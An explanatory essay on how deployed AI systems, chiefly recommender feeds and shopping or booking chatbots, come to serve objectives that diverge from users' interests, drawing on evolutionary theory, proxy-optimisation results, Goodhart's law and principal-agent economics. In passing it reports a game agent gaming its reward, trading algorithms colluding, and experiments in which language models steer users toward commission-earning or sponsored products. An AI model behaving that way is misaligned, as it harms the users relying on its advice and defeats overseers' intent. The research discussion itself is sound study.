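# Whose Fitness an AI System Optimises: How the Objectives of Deployed Systems Diverge from Human Interests

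## What does it mean to ask whose fitness an AI system optimises?

Recommender systems choose what people watch and read. Trading systems buy and sell with investors' money, and hospitals, agencies and employers use software to decide who gets extra care, a benefit or a shift. The companies and public bodies behind these systems present them as serving the viewer, the investor or the patient. Whether they do is an old question about tools and their owners, but a newer way of asking it borrows from evolutionary biology. Engineers copy, alter and discard software, and some versions may survive for reasons that have little to do with the user. To ask whose fitness an AI system optimises is to ask who, or what, gains from the traits of the surviving versions.

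When a viewer opens a video app, a ranking model (a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights) estimates how long the viewer would watch each of many clips, and the app plays the clips with the highest estimates. The viewer may gain an evening's amusement or lose an hour's sleep. The company gains viewing time and sells some of it to advertisers, who gain customers if the advertisements work. If viewing time rises after the model's launch, the engineers keep the model, run it on more servers and build next year's version on top of it. The model has then left more copies than the version it replaced, which is roughly what biologists mean by fitness, although this doesn't benefit the model in the way that sleep benefits the viewer. A ranking model's fitness can rise while its viewers or advertisers get a worse deal.

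### Two meanings of "fitness"

Computer scientists use "fitness" to mean something else, a score that the programmer defines before an evolutionary algorithm runs. Such an algorithm solves a problem by breeding candidate solutions. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, describe one that looks for an equation to fit a set of data. It starts with 100 candidate equations. The fitness of each is the inverse of its prediction error, so a smaller error means a higher score. The program picks 50 parents at random, with better odds for higher scores, and makes 50 children by swapping pieces between the parents and adding random changes. The parents and children together form the next 100 candidates. Engineers used similar evolutionary methods to design an antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft.

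An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate first, and its chance of reproducing depends on that score. In nature, reproduction comes first, and a biologist then counts a moth's offspring and calls the result its fitness. Eiben and Smith begin their comparison of the two processes with this difference. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* concludes that evolutionary robotics, in which programs breed robot bodies and controllers, therefore models artificial selection, such as dog breeding, rather than natural selection.

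Both meanings of "fitness" have a counterpart in the feed's ranking model. Its engineers probably trained one model by adjusting its weights step by step, which is the usual method, rather than using an evolutionary algorithm. Still, the quantity they trained it to increase, such as predicted viewing time, plays the same role as the programmer's score. "Objective" is a clearer name for that quantity. "Fitness" can then keep its biological sense of how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals, which for software means how widely people copy, deploy or retain it. The two often rise together, because engineers tend to keep what scores well. But a model with the best score in every test may cost too much to run, and a mediocre one may spread across an industry because anybody can download it for free.

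### What natural selection requires, in moths and in software

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so prolific parents tend to have prolific young. While all three hold, the population will change.

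Lewontin noted that the principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would satisfy them as well as genetic inheritance does. The variants also don't have to compete for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, selection is already under way. This generality lets people apply the principles to software.

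Variation is easy to see in the video feed, because the company runs several versions of its ranking model side by side, with different training data or different settings for how far to favour new clips. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists algorithms, data sources and computing resources as ways in which AI agents vary. Inheritance holds when the next version starts from the code, weights or logs of the last one, or when engineers train a new model on an old model's outputs (distillation). It would fail, or nearly fail, if a team threw everything away and began again. Unequal reproduction happens when the company compares two versions on live traffic, gives the winner to every viewer and deletes the loser. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe AI lineages in much these terms, and add that the software doesn't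 need to intend to reproduce.

*Evolutionary Pressures*, part of the online textbook AI Safety Book, argues that people should by default expect "selfish" systems, optimised for their own reproduction and not for human wellbeing. The three conditions alone are not enough to establish this. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, reads Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement: if a trait varies, passes to offspring and affects their number, one may expect it to evolve. Which traits spread depends on the environment. In the AI Safety Book's own example, people will more often copy models that seem more useful, and whether that is good or bad depends on who judges usefulness and how well.

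Lewontin was also wary of his own generalisation, remarking that biologists had come to accept selection among units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution applies to ranking models. They meet the three conditions, but selection may not explain much of what they do, because engineers also redesign them on purpose. Biologists use a formula called the Price equation to separate the change due to selection from the rest.

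### Why a trait spreads and what its bearer pursues

A trait can spread because of one effect while the creature that has it pursues something else. Human appetite is the standard example. For most of human history calories were scarce, and people who liked sugar and fat ate more of them when they could and, on average, left more surviving children. A man who buys a doughnut today does so because he wants to eat it, not because he wants descendants. The liking has outlasted the scarcity that made it useful, and it may shorten his life where sugar is cheap.

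Contraception makes the gap clearer. Sexual desire spread because sex led to children, yet a couple on the pill pursue sex and closeness while deliberately preventing conception. For any trait, we can therefore ask which of its effects made it more common and, separately, what, if anything, its bearer is trying to bring about. The same distinction applies to the ranking model. One version may have replaced another because it held viewers for longer and so brought in more money, but the model computes only an estimate of how long a given viewer will watch a given clip. That calculation need not take the model's own future copies into account.

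It is tempting to sum up the human case by saying that evolution optimised people for genetic fitness and that people then went off and wanted other things. That sentence treats fitness as a goal, and there is a good argument that it is only a measure. Suppose that a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 50 pale and 50 dark ones, and that the young take their parents' colour. She breeds from 40 of the pale moths and 20 of the dark, and each of these leaves ten young. The pale moths have left 400 young from 50 individuals, a fitness of 8, and the dark moths 200 from 50, a fitness of 4. To get the pale share of the next generation, multiply the old share by the pale fitness and divide by the average fitness:

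0.5 × 8 / 6 = 0.67

It would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising the fitness of moths. She wanted pale moths, and the 8 and the 4 measure how strongly she favoured them. If she had preferred dark moths, they would have had the 8. If hungry birds replaced the breeder, the arithmetic would be the same, but nobody would be aiming for a particular colour.

Academic biology supports this reading. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* (2013) argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can be stated without the word. An experiment that Lewontin reports illustrates the same point with molecules. Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA copy themselves in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant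 mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled in 1.0 minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Similarly, a company's best ranking model can become one of its worst when the company changes what it counts as success.

A common argument in AI safety holds that evolution optimised people for fitness, yet people do not want fitness, so a trained AI system may well not want what its developers trained it for. If fitness was never a fixed target, the argument's first premise is doubtful. Selection favoured particular traits at particular times, such as hunger, lust, affection for one's children and concern for one's standing, and people on the whole still act on them. Even contraception is less of a departure from this pattern than it seems, because foragers limited the number of children they raised long before the pill, by infanticide and neglect among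 other means. On this view, training a system on one constant objective resembles breeding for a single trait such as paleness, and the system should stick to the objective rather well.

The reply is that men know they could father dozens of children through sperm banks with very little effort, yet hardly any try. What people pursue is therefore very far from the number of offspring, which is what selection would reward. Both sides seem partly right, since people do pursue things that selection favoured but hardly ever fitness itself. The debate settles less than one might hope for the viewer of the feed, because a model that consistently optimises viewing time is only as good for her as viewing time is.

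### Who benefits?

Asking who gains from a trait, without assuming the obvious answer, goes back to arguments about genes. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins calls living bodies "survival machines". Bodies die, while copies of genes carry on through one body after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines the terms that grew from this idea. A replicator is the thing that passes on copies of itself, and a vehicle is the larger thing, usually an organism, through which the replicator has its effects and on which selection acts directly.

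What spreads the genes usually also keeps the body going, so the distinction matters only sometimes. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle in the cell multiplies by suppressing the normal kind. A mould that ends up with only the abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant even though selection among moulds opposes it, so asking what is good for the mould will not explain why the mutant is there.

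The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the question to culture under its Latin name, *cui bono*. In *The Evolution of Culture*, he describes the usual account, which treats songs, recipes and soft drinks as goods. Coca-Cola bottles spread around the world because people prefer to buy a Coke. If advertising has fooled them, the desires of the advertisers, or of whoever hired them, explain the outcome. Dennett argues that this account leaves out another possibility, that cultural items may have features that benefit only the items themselves. He compares this to an ant that climbs a stalk of grass, which does the ant no good. A parasitic worm, the lancet fluke, has invaded the ant's brain, and the fluke can only reproduce inside a sheep, which may eat the grass. In a later abstract, *The Utility of the Meme Perspective*, Dennett (2018) writes that cultural items have a fitness of their own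 that depends only indirectly on the fitness of the people who carry them.

The buyer, the seller, the advertiser and the thing itself correspond to the four candidates in the video feed example. Dennett also supplies a test for choosing among them. He says a benefit explains nothing until someone can show how it feeds back into copying. The viewer's enjoyment therefore explains the ranking model's behaviour only so far as it affects which version the engineers keep. If they choose versions by viewing time alone, and some viewers stay for an hour that they regret, then viewing time explains the model's behaviour. The comparison with flukes can mislead, though, because some organisms that live in a host help it rather than harm it as flukes and viruses do. Whether any AI system should be called a parasite depends on the evidence.

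In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich accepted that human beings are, in Dawkins's sense, vehicles for their genes. He concluded that a person's interests differ from the replication of her genes, and that she has no reason to favour replication when the two conflict. Dennett had made a similar point, that people who have taken up a culture have things to live for that genetic fitness does not account for.

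### Interests, and whose

We have not yet said what ought to count as good for the viewer, and reproductive fitness is a bad measure of it. Suppose the feed buried accurate videos about contraception, and some viewers had more children than they wanted as a result. Their reproductive fitness would go up, but they would be worse off by nearly any standard they would accept. Or suppose a hospital's software moves a seventy-year-old woman up the waiting list for a new hip. The operation will probably have little effect on how many descendants she has, but it may give her ten years of walking without pain.

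Divergence, the gap between what a system brings about and what is good for people, therefore has to be measured against people's interests rather than births. The standard for judging those interests depends on the system. For an investor, it might be the return after fees at a level of risk she agreed to; for a patient, it might be health. The standard is harder to set for a viewer, because what she clicks on tonight may conflict with what she would say next week about how she spent the evening, and somebody has to decide which counts.

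It also matters which people's interests are meant. The operator is the company or agency that runs a system and chooses its objective. The user is the person the operator presents the system as serving. An affected party bears the system's effects without running or using it, like a girl who has never opened an app but whose classmates share a humiliating clip of her that its feed keeps promoting. A person's role depends on the system. An advertiser is a customer of the feed's operator and helps to fund the feed's objective, but he is a user of the separate system that sells advertising space, and that system may spend his money badly. The same change can also affect users differently. A ranking change that adds ten minutes to the average visit may raise the operator's income and please a bored commuter but make a fifteen-year-old lose sleep.

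## How can a system come to serve something other than the interests of the people it acts for?

When a video feed keeps a fifteen-year-old awake until one in the morning, at least four things may have gone wrong, and fixing one may do nothing about the others.

The engineers may have trained the feed on an incomplete proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and this one counts minutes watched but leaves out sleep. The company may also have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from late-night viewing and would still do so if it could measure perfectly how rested its viewers were. A third possible cause is interaction among learners. Several feeds compete for the same teenagers, each adjusts to the others, and they settle into a pattern that no company intended. The fourth is selective retention, in which companies keep or drop systems by some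 criterion other than human benefit, and a harmful behaviour survives because the systems that have it happen to be kept.

### Telling the routes apart

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use two stories about a man called Mark to distinguish an incomplete proxy from a conflict of interest. In both, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement (such as clicks, shares and viewing time) on a social network, and the model makes its users more politically polarised. The code and the harm could be identical in both stories, but in one Mark is dismayed to discover the polarisation, while in the other he discovers it and does not change course.

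This suggests testing an operator by showing it the harm and offering it an objective that takes the harm into account. An operator that had merely left something out should want to switch, while one with a conflict of interest will keep the old objective until a law or a scandal makes that expensive. The operator's actions are better evidence than its statements, because it can express dismay without changing anything. An honest omission can also become a conflict of interest if the operator grows used to the income and then declines to correct the objective.

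Learning systems can cause harm through their interaction even when each one pursues its own user's interest. Suppose that 2,000 drivers cross a town each morning. The main road always takes 30 minutes. A side street takes 10 minutes, plus one more for every hundred cars on it. Each driver's navigation app learns which route is quicker and sends its driver there, so cars move to the side street until all 2,000 are on it and it takes 30 minutes too. If the apps had sent only half of the drivers that way, those drivers would have arrived in 20 minutes and the average trip would have taken 25. Each app had a sensible objective and an honest maker, but together they made no one's trip faster than the main road and made the side street noisier for its residents. Trading algorithms that learn to collude without being instructed to are another example. To detect this kind of harm, researchers can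 run one system alone, or freeze its rivals so that they stop adapting, and see whether the harm fades.

The evidence of selective retention is in a system's history. A hospital group might try ten programs for scheduling nurses' shifts and each year drop the one that costs most to maintain. If the cheaper programs also happen to leave shorter gaps between shifts, short gaps will become more common, although no program's objective mentions them and no manager wanted them. The evidence would be a difference in those gaps between the programs the group kept and the ones it dropped.

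### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete proxy does harm. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and would like more of each. For a feed, these are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of what people see and the well-being of the community. Limited resources (in the feed, users' attention and screen space) prevent her from having as much of everything as she would like. She can't change the world herself, so she gives a robot (their word for any AI system) a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

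Designers may leave some of people's interests out of a system's objective because they are hard to measure, rather than through carelessness. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. A health system that ranks patients by the cost of their care rather than by how ill they are similarly substitutes something easier to measure for what matters.

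Two attributes are enough to see what happens. Let *v* be the viewer's enjoyment from viewing and *s* her sleep, each on a scale that starts at zero. Her utility, which measures how well off she is, is the sum of the two, and the resource limit has the same form as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example:

U = v + s, where v² + s² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each further unit of viewing reduces sleep by more than the last. The feed starts with a modest amount of viewing, and the designer sets it to increase viewing.

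| Viewing (the proxy) | Sleep | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The viewer gains at first, giving up 1.6 of sleep for 3.2 of viewing. An engineer who checked at that point would conclude that viewing time was a good measure of how well the feed served her. After 7.1 she starts to lose, even though viewing time, the proxy, rises in every row. The final step takes 2.8 of sleep to add 0.4 of viewing and leaves her worse off than before the feed began to optimise.

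Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers the bottom row. If the process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If any sleep remained, the robot could score higher by taking a little of it and spending the freed attention on viewing, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the proxy does not penalise sleep.

How bad it is to end at the minimum depends on what the minimum is. The paper's main theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however low, there are two conditions under which the robot will eventually bring the human to that level or below it, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses.

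One condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. This fails if an hour of viewing always displaces exactly one hour of sleep and the viewer values the two equally however little sleep she has left. The feed could then displace all of her sleep without making her worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility added by a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if returns diminish so that every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

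The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the girl's phone locks at midnight, her sleep can't drop below 5. The feed then stops at 8.7 of viewing and her utility is 13.7, which is still higher than the 12.4 she started with, even though the feed's objective omits her sleep. If her sleep could fall to zero, her utility would end at 10. For losses to be unlimited, the omitted attribute would have to be able to keep getting worse.

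The theorem describes where optimisation ends, but not how soon the decline begins or how close any real feed has come to that point. It also assumes that the designer never revises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop that assumption and others in turn to see what would help.

Their simplest remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, but the robot may be unable to raise the proxy at all. In the example, fixing sleep at 9.6 leaves no room for more viewing. If some attention had been unused at the start, with viewing at 2 and sleep at 8, the feed could have raised viewing to 6 and utility from 10 to 14. In practice, it is hard to tell a system not to change a large set of things that nobody has listed.

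The alternative is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This can't help if the robot may be wasteful, because it might sacrifice a lot of sleep for very little viewing before anyone steps in, and the only safe course is to switch it off at once. The proof therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up sleep only when doing so increases viewing. The designer can then name the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, let the robot make a small move, and look again. Each such move provably raises utility, as long as the robot changes things slowly compared with how often the designer steps in. At the start of the example, the sensitivity of viewing is 0.18 and that of sleep is 0.05, so "more viewing" is a good instruction. At 7.1 the two are equal, and the designer should stop. If both remedies are combined, so that the robot trades only the most sensitive attribute against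 the least sensitive one and leaves the rest alone, the process reaches the best state that the resources allow.

These remedies require the designer to know how much people currently care about each attribute, including the ones she left out because she couldn't measure them. She no longer has to list everything that matters in advance, but she must notice in time when something unlisted starts to matter more.

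In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of systems exploiting a faulty objective have been benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives good results. Capability matters similarly in the viewing example, where a feed too weak to push viewing past 7.1 would have served the girl best. But the catastrophes in the paper require a system that can thoroughly rearrange its surroundings, and a program that picks among existing clips can do far less.

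### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

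Several mechanisms hide under that sentence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four, which it takes from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal are only loosely related. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom can't play.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so at the extremes. The viewing example is of this kind.
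- Causal: the measure and the goal go together because something else produces both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the case of long answers, which may tend to be good because informative answers run long. A system that learns to write at length doesn't thereby become informative.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the measure on purpose, as when people who upload videos pad them out to collect more viewing time.

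The adage is too strong as a universal claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Suppose a feed ranks a million clips by expected viewing time, and for most clips this is close to how glad people will be to have watched. If large gaps are vanishingly rare, the clips at the top are mostly there on merit, and harder selection does no damage. But if a few clips hold people for an hour for reasons unrelated to enjoyment, those clips rise to the top of the list and fill more of it as the feed selects harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak where further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, and strong where it becomes harmful. Since every measure is imperfect, a critic of the feed has to show that the gaps are large among the clips it selects.

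### When the operator wants something else

So far we have assumed that the designer wants the viewer to be well off. Economists have a long-standing theory for cases where this assumption isn't safe. It calls the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent, and it allows them to have different aims. For example, a homeowner wants a sound roof, while the builder wants to be paid and to finish early.

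*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains the theory of incomplete contracts to computer scientists. Ideally, a contract would be complete, stating what the agent will receive for every action in every circumstance. People can rarely write one because they can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee costs too much, and courts couldn't verify some of it. Designers of AI systems leave gaps in their objectives for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

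Hidden information makes the problem worse. The agent may know more than the principal about the costs of the job, which leads to adverse selection, or the principal may be unable to see what the agent does, which leads to moral hazard. The principal can sometimes get around this by selling the agent the whole project. A taxi owner who charges a driver a fixed daily rent and lets him keep the fares doesn't need to watch how hard he works. It is hard to see how a viewer could do the same, because the return on a well-chosen evening's viewing is her own enjoyment and rest, which the company can't collect.

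In a commercial feed, the viewer delegates the choice of clips to the company, and the company delegates it to a model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies most directly to the company and its model. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, human agents have their own aims, while an AI system and its designer in principle share the goal that the designer sets. The viewer's relation to the company is the older kind, in which the agent has its own aims, and it leaves plenty of room for moral hazard because she never sees the clips that the feed left out.

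Many operators connect buyers with several sellers and earn more from some items than from others. Suppose a shopping assistant can recommend either of two kettles. The better one earns the operator a £1 commission per sale, and 90 out of 100 shoppers buy it if the assistant recommends it, bringing in £90. The worse one earns £3 per sale and 60 shoppers buy it, bringing in £180. An assistant that maximises commission therefore recommends the worse kettle. If shoppers could easily see the difference and only 25 bought the worse kettle, it would bring in £75, and the assistant would recommend the better one. The operator's incentive to promote a worse product thus depends on how much users can find out for themselves.

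Biased advice doesn't always harm the people who receive it, however, so evidence that a platform favours some sellers isn't enough to show that its users lose. In *A model of biased intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) study consumers who choose among sellers on the advice of a biased intermediary. The effect depends on whether sellers and consumers gain from the same things or one side gains at the other's expense. A free news site funded by advertising probably fits the first case, since better articles both please readers and raise income. If an intermediary favours that site, the site has more reason to invest in its articles, and readers can end up better off than under neutral advice. Where interests conflict, as they do over price, the favoured firm offers a worse deal and bias hurts consumers. In an earlier version of the model, de Cornière and Taylor find that the favoured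 firm charges higher prices.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when the user's interest and the company's income diverge. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the main experiment in *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026). In it, 23 models acted as flight-booking assistants, and each had to choose between a cheaper flight and a more expensive one that would earn the platform a commission. The researchers presented the company's interest as a suggestion rather than an order. Models could still depart from the recommendation that was better for the user, though how far they did so varied considerably.

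People also follow such advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 participants choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly picked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so any extra demand for those books had to come from the promotion rather than their quality. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Users may have a simple defence, at least for now. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect in all of them. The paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, where neither educating users nor comparison sites would help.

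These laboratory results don't establish that any commercial chatbot behaves this way. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. The company says they do not influence the answers, and Portfolio reports that they appear as separate elements, so the subtler distortions of wording that Wu and colleagues looked for can't yet arise there in that form. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and proposes advertisements. OpenAI put the program's revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. The separation protects users as long as OpenAI maintains it, but the income gives the company a continuing reason to relax it. Better models won't necessarily remove that reason. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbots funded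 by subscriptions and advertising, points out that a more capable assistant better understands what a shopper needs, which also makes its advertising more valuable.

### Misaligned with whom?

If Mark doesn't change course, his model does what he built it to do. Korinek and Balwit say such a system has direct alignment, because it pursues its operator's goals, but lacks social alignment, because it disregards the other people it affects. They also observe that several well-known definitions of AI alignment refer to "our" objectives or "human interests" without specifying whose.

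A feed that maximises advertising revenue may serve its owner exactly as intended, so whether it is misaligned depends on whose interests we mean. In the example of viewing and sleep, if the company cares about the viewer's sleep, its proxy is incomplete and the bottom row of the table is a failure by the company's own standard. If the company cares only about viewing, the proxy leaves out nothing it wants and the same row is a success, although the girl's utility is 10 in both cases.

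The difference matters most for the remedy. Better measurement and more frequent revision help a company that wants its viewers to sleep. If a company doesn't want that, better engineering only produces the outcome in the bottom row sooner, and change has to come from outside, through law, competition or users who leave. Korinek and Balwit caution that most societies permit some losses to others, as when a firm improves its product and takes customers from its rivals. Identifying who loses from a system therefore makes the complaint precise, but does not by itself show that the operator did wrong.

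For each route, the table lists the likely winners and losers and the evidence that would reveal it. A single system may well appear in more than one row.

| Route | Who gains | Who loses | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proxy | Often users and operator at first, perhaps nobody in the end | Users or affected parties, and an operator who meant to serve them | The proxy keeps rising while direct measures of the omitted thing fall; the operator changes the objective when it learns of this |
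| Conflict of interest | The operator and whoever pays it | Users, or people who never use the system | Recommendations change when payments change and the items stay the same; the operator knows of the harm and keeps the objective |
| Interaction among learners | Sometimes nobody, sometimes all the operators together | Users of all the systems, or outsiders | The harm fades when one system runs alone or its rivals stop adapting |
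| Selective retention | Whoever sells or runs the surviving systems, if anyone | Anyone whose interests the criterion for keeping systems ignores | The harmful trait is commoner among systems that operators kept than among those they dropped, although no objective rewarded it |

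## Do recommender systems give their users what they want?

A social media company can't directly observe what its users want, but it can record nearly everything they do in its app. Most large feeds therefore rank posts by how users are likely to react, and treat a reaction as a sign that the user wanted the post. Economists call wants inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and wants that people report when asked stated preferences. The two often differ. If they always matched, a feed that maximised engagement would serve its users well, whatever its owner's motives. Researchers have begun to measure how much they differ.

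### How a feed ranks posts

When a reader opens a feed, the software first gathers perhaps a thousand recent posts from accounts she follows and from strangers. A model then predicts how likely she is to have each of several reactions to each post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes Twitter's April 2023 system, which predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results to score the post, and ranks the posts from highest score to lowest.

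The company chooses the weights, and they can matter as much as the predictions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X (formerly Twitter) weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a reader follows an old friend, who has posted a photo of her garden, and a politician the reader strongly dislikes but likes to keep track of.

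| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both count 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's garden | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Politician's speech | 1% | 5% | 0.06 | 1.36 |

With equal weights, the garden ranks first. With a weight of 27 on replies, the speech scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.36 and ranks first, although the reader is twenty times as likely to like the garden. Any reply weight above 4.75 reverses the order. If she then writes an angry reply, it becomes another example from which the model predicts that she will reply to such posts, so she will probably see more of them.

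Nobody at the company has to want her to be angry. A reply takes more effort than a like and gives someone else a reason to come back, so an engineer might honestly take it as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the reply prediction contributed most to "ragebait" in people's feeds. According to Bier, X recently multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the example, the change would raise the garden post's score to 0.20 + 15 × 27 × 0.01 = 4.25, well above the politician's. Changing a weight after learning its effect suggests a mistake more than a conflict of interest, though having fewer angry readers may also be good for business.

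### When longer visits mean less benefit

A company that wants only to make its users happy can still misjudge what they want if it has only their behaviour to go on, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. He may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

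Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts to the item in front of it and, if the item appeals, goes straight on to the next. The reflective one looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all and, whenever the impulsive one is not interested, whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective one's preferences as what the user actually wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

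- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while that self still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing during that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is enjoying the feed. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second, she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W, because she gets nothing from them and could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives

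Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten items on an average visit. The company then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
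| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column, which looks like steady progress until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the user with zero benefit.

A longer visit can also mean that the user is better off. If the company found more interesting material, so that she wanted 14 items rather than ten, and nothing tempted her impulsive self to keep going, she would view 14 items and gain 7. At a moreishness of 0.8 in the table, she also views 14 items but gains only 1. The company would record the same length of visit in both cases.

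Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5, before falling to zero when p is about 0.9 and she is viewing nearly 19 items. She would therefore be better off if the company reduced p to 0.5 than if it removed everything moreish.

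The company in this model already means well, so changing its motives would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in built by an altruistic outsider would make the same error if it reordered the feed using the same records. A second kind of information would help, such as users' answers when asked what they want, and so would a better idea of which content resembles chips and which resembles salad.

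The model assumes that the reflective self can predict fairly well whether a visit will leave her worse off. Her benefit therefore never drops below zero, because she would stop coming if it did. If people underestimate how long they will stay, they could keep using a feed that leaves them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This is roughly what one would expect if many users were near the bottom of the table.

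### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli and colleagues studied this question with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether each one was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

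Both sets reflect the participant's choice of accounts, but only the first also reflects Twitter's ranking. If the first set is angrier, the common explanation for angry feeds, that people choose to follow angry accounts, doesn't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't fully separate the ranking from people's choices, because over the years the ranking also influences whom they follow.

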